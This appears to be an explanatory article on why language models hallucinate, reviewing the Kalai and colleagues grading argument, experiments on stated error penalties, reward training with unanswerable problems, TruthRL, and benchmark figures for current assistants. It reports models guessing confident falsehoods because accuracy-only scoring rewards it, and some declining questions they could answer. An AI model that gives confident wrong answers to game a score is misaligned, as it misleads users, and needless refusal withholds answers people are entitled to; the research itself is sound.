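The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the basic idea isn't new. The researchers acknowledge this and claim originality mainly for the link between producing statements and sorting them, and for stating the penalty in the question.

Another objection concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) observes that a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth based on meaning. The framework counts any statement that the source of the training text could contain as a fact. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors and assuming that the training text contains no errors, though someone still has to decide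 which statements are valid. The penalty rule doesn't depend on either framework, because it only needs a grader who can recognize a correct answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that better models won't solve the problem without a change to the grading. Accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but a model can always decline. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that searches and finds nothing still does better on most tests by guessing.

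The argument is harder to defend when it moves from tests to training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". A benchmark score affects a model only if developers use it to make decisions, such as which data to train on or which version to release. They surely do this to some extent, but the argument includes no estimate of how many hallucinations result. New scoring rules for benchmarks also wouldn't correct a reward model that scores a fluent falsehood above an admission of ignorance, as Anthropic's did on the question about presidential electors.

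### A test with stated penalties

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It corrects the penalty for the 75% threshold to 3 and adds an experiment testing four assistants on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions.

The researchers wanted to know whether a developer who looked only at test scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method has a model answer each question twice and judge whether the answers agree. The model gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The table shows the results without and with this method. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. In the last two columns, the question included an explanation of how errors would count.

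| Model | Correct, no scoring rule stated | Wrong, no scoring rule stated | Score, told that errors cost nothing | Score, told that errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

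With GPT-5, the method removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method for all four models. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, it improved every score.

The improvement in the fourth column is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used a different method there. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers told the models never to abstain, so the models picked the better of their two answers. This shows that a second attempt can help a model guess, but not that a method based on abstaining can improve accuracy.

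Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the extra method. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly when told to make its best guess, compared with 37% when the question stated no rule, so it had evidently been declining questions that it could sometimes get right. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when told that each error would lose one point, whereas its ordinary answers would have scored 0.02 under the same rule.

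But the models didn't adjust enough and still guessed too often, even though they were told exactly how confident they needed to be. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra method, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Someone who wants the heating value of coke won't usually mention whether it is for a quiz or a furnace. A test with stated penalties measures whether a model can follow a given threshold, but not whether it can choose a sensible one. The scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 24.8, but check a table".

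### Training on correct answers alone

If rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, training a model this way should make it abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with problems that have no answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A fixed rule gave 1 for an answer that matched the answer key and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The experiment used no raters and no reward model.

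Researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini create unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, a set of consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, is written on a blackboard and one number is erased. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single solution. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

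Every question in the experiment included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply to 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set written by people, before training and 8% after. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares the two kinds of training. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy is a simple average over the study's five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

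| Model | Declined on UMWP: ordinary → 10% unanswerable | Declined on SelfAware: ordinary → 10% unanswerable | Accuracy: ordinary → 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

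Accuracy therefore fell by 2 to 4 points on average as abstention rose. The largest drop on any one test was 10 points, but that test had only 40 problems. Some of this loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of them correct. Training on some of the rest may have taught the models to decline problems they could have solved.

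Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect, and the smallest model needed 30% before it reliably declined to answer them. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

The average rewards help explain this. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, saying "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average, while answering earns 0.9 times the chance of solving an answerable problem. Declining is then better only if that chance is below 11%. If half the problems are unanswerable, declining earns 0.5 and answering earns at most 0.5. The models could clearly recognize many of the unanswerable problems, but when they were unsure, a larger share of such problems gave them more reason to decline.

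The results on factual questions are less convincing than they look in the table. All the SelfAware questions in the experiment were unanswerable, and all the answerable problems were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline every question outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware. Shi, Zhao and Song interpret the results as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but testing this would also require factual questions that the models could answer.

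The reward also doesn't train a model to admit ignorance when an answer exists. The coke question has an answer, so "I don't know" would earn 0 under this rule, the same as a false 28.0. A model that correctly classified the question as answerable would never score lower by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

### Three different rewards

*TruthRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and false answers. The paper compares this method with ordinary training for accuracy. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more accurate but made it hallucinate much more, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

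With three rewards, the share of false answers in the paper's main example fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The truthfulness score, by default the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. Adding the two figures for each model gives the share of correct answers, which rose from about 49% to 57%. Abstentions, the remainder, rose from about 8% to 24%.

In this example, accuracy did not fall as abstention rose. The training must have taught the model to answer enough additional questions correctly, perhaps by making better use of what it knew or of any documents it had, to outweigh the correct answers it lost by abstaining. Abstaining may still have lowered accuracy relative to guessing, since the ordinary training also improved accuracy and a copy trained to guess might have got even more questions right.

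If the rewards were 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, like the weights in the truthfulness score, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is reasonable for trivia but low for a medication dose. A developer who wants a more cautious model could use the rule above to set a larger penalty, but the model would then probably withhold more correct answers.

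### Current assistants

Recent independent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test that supplied the coke question. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy.

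The figures below are rough estimates, calculated from the published scores, of how often Claude Fable 5.1 (at its "max" setting) and Gemini 4 Carbon (at "high") were right, wrong or neither. They don't all add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

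Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more false ones. Claude is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, and Gemini is better if it does more. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 45, assuming neither changed its behaviour when told about the penalty.

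Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest published hallucination rate, at 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. But its net score ranks no higher than third, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older version of the test, in early September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Jackson and colleagues reported was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

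The best assistants have improved quickly. In November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and in early September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The October scores aren't directly comparable with these because the revision removed questions that had become too easy.

More knowledgeable models didn't always make fewer errors during this period. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it must have gotten about 37% of the questions wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that GPT-5.5 answered "I don't know" less often than its peers.

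### Why the figures don't identify the guidelines

The scores could differ because Anthropic told its raters to prefer a best guess and Google told its raters to reward caution, but other differences in training could also explain them. Google might have used a larger penalty for errors in reinforcement learning, or included more unanswerable questions. Anthropic might have trained on more tests that reward only correct answers. In the experiment on unanswerable mathematics problems, models largely stopped saying "I don't know" with no raters involved, so a model that rarely abstains isn't evidence of bad rating guidelines.

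Preference data could also have the opposite effect from what the guideline writers intended. Raters may mark down an honest "I don't know" as unhelpful even if their instructions call for it, and a reward model may exaggerate their preference for confident answers. Safety training can add refusals that a test counts as abstentions.

OpenAI's published principles rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues note, but they don't assign numerical scores. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits this ranking, so a model could follow it whether it answers at 10% confidence or only at 90%.

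Settings outside training also make scores harder to compare. Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort, with slightly different scores. The Claude entries also specify a fallback, apparently another model that can take over some requests, so their scores may not reflect one model alone.

Measuring the effect of the guidelines would require an experiment that changes only the instructions to raters, which OpenAI didn't run for InstructGPT. Outsiders can run such an experiment on small open models, as researchers have done with unanswerable problems. They can't do it for Claude or Gemini without the preference data, the other rewards and the model from before it was trained on them.
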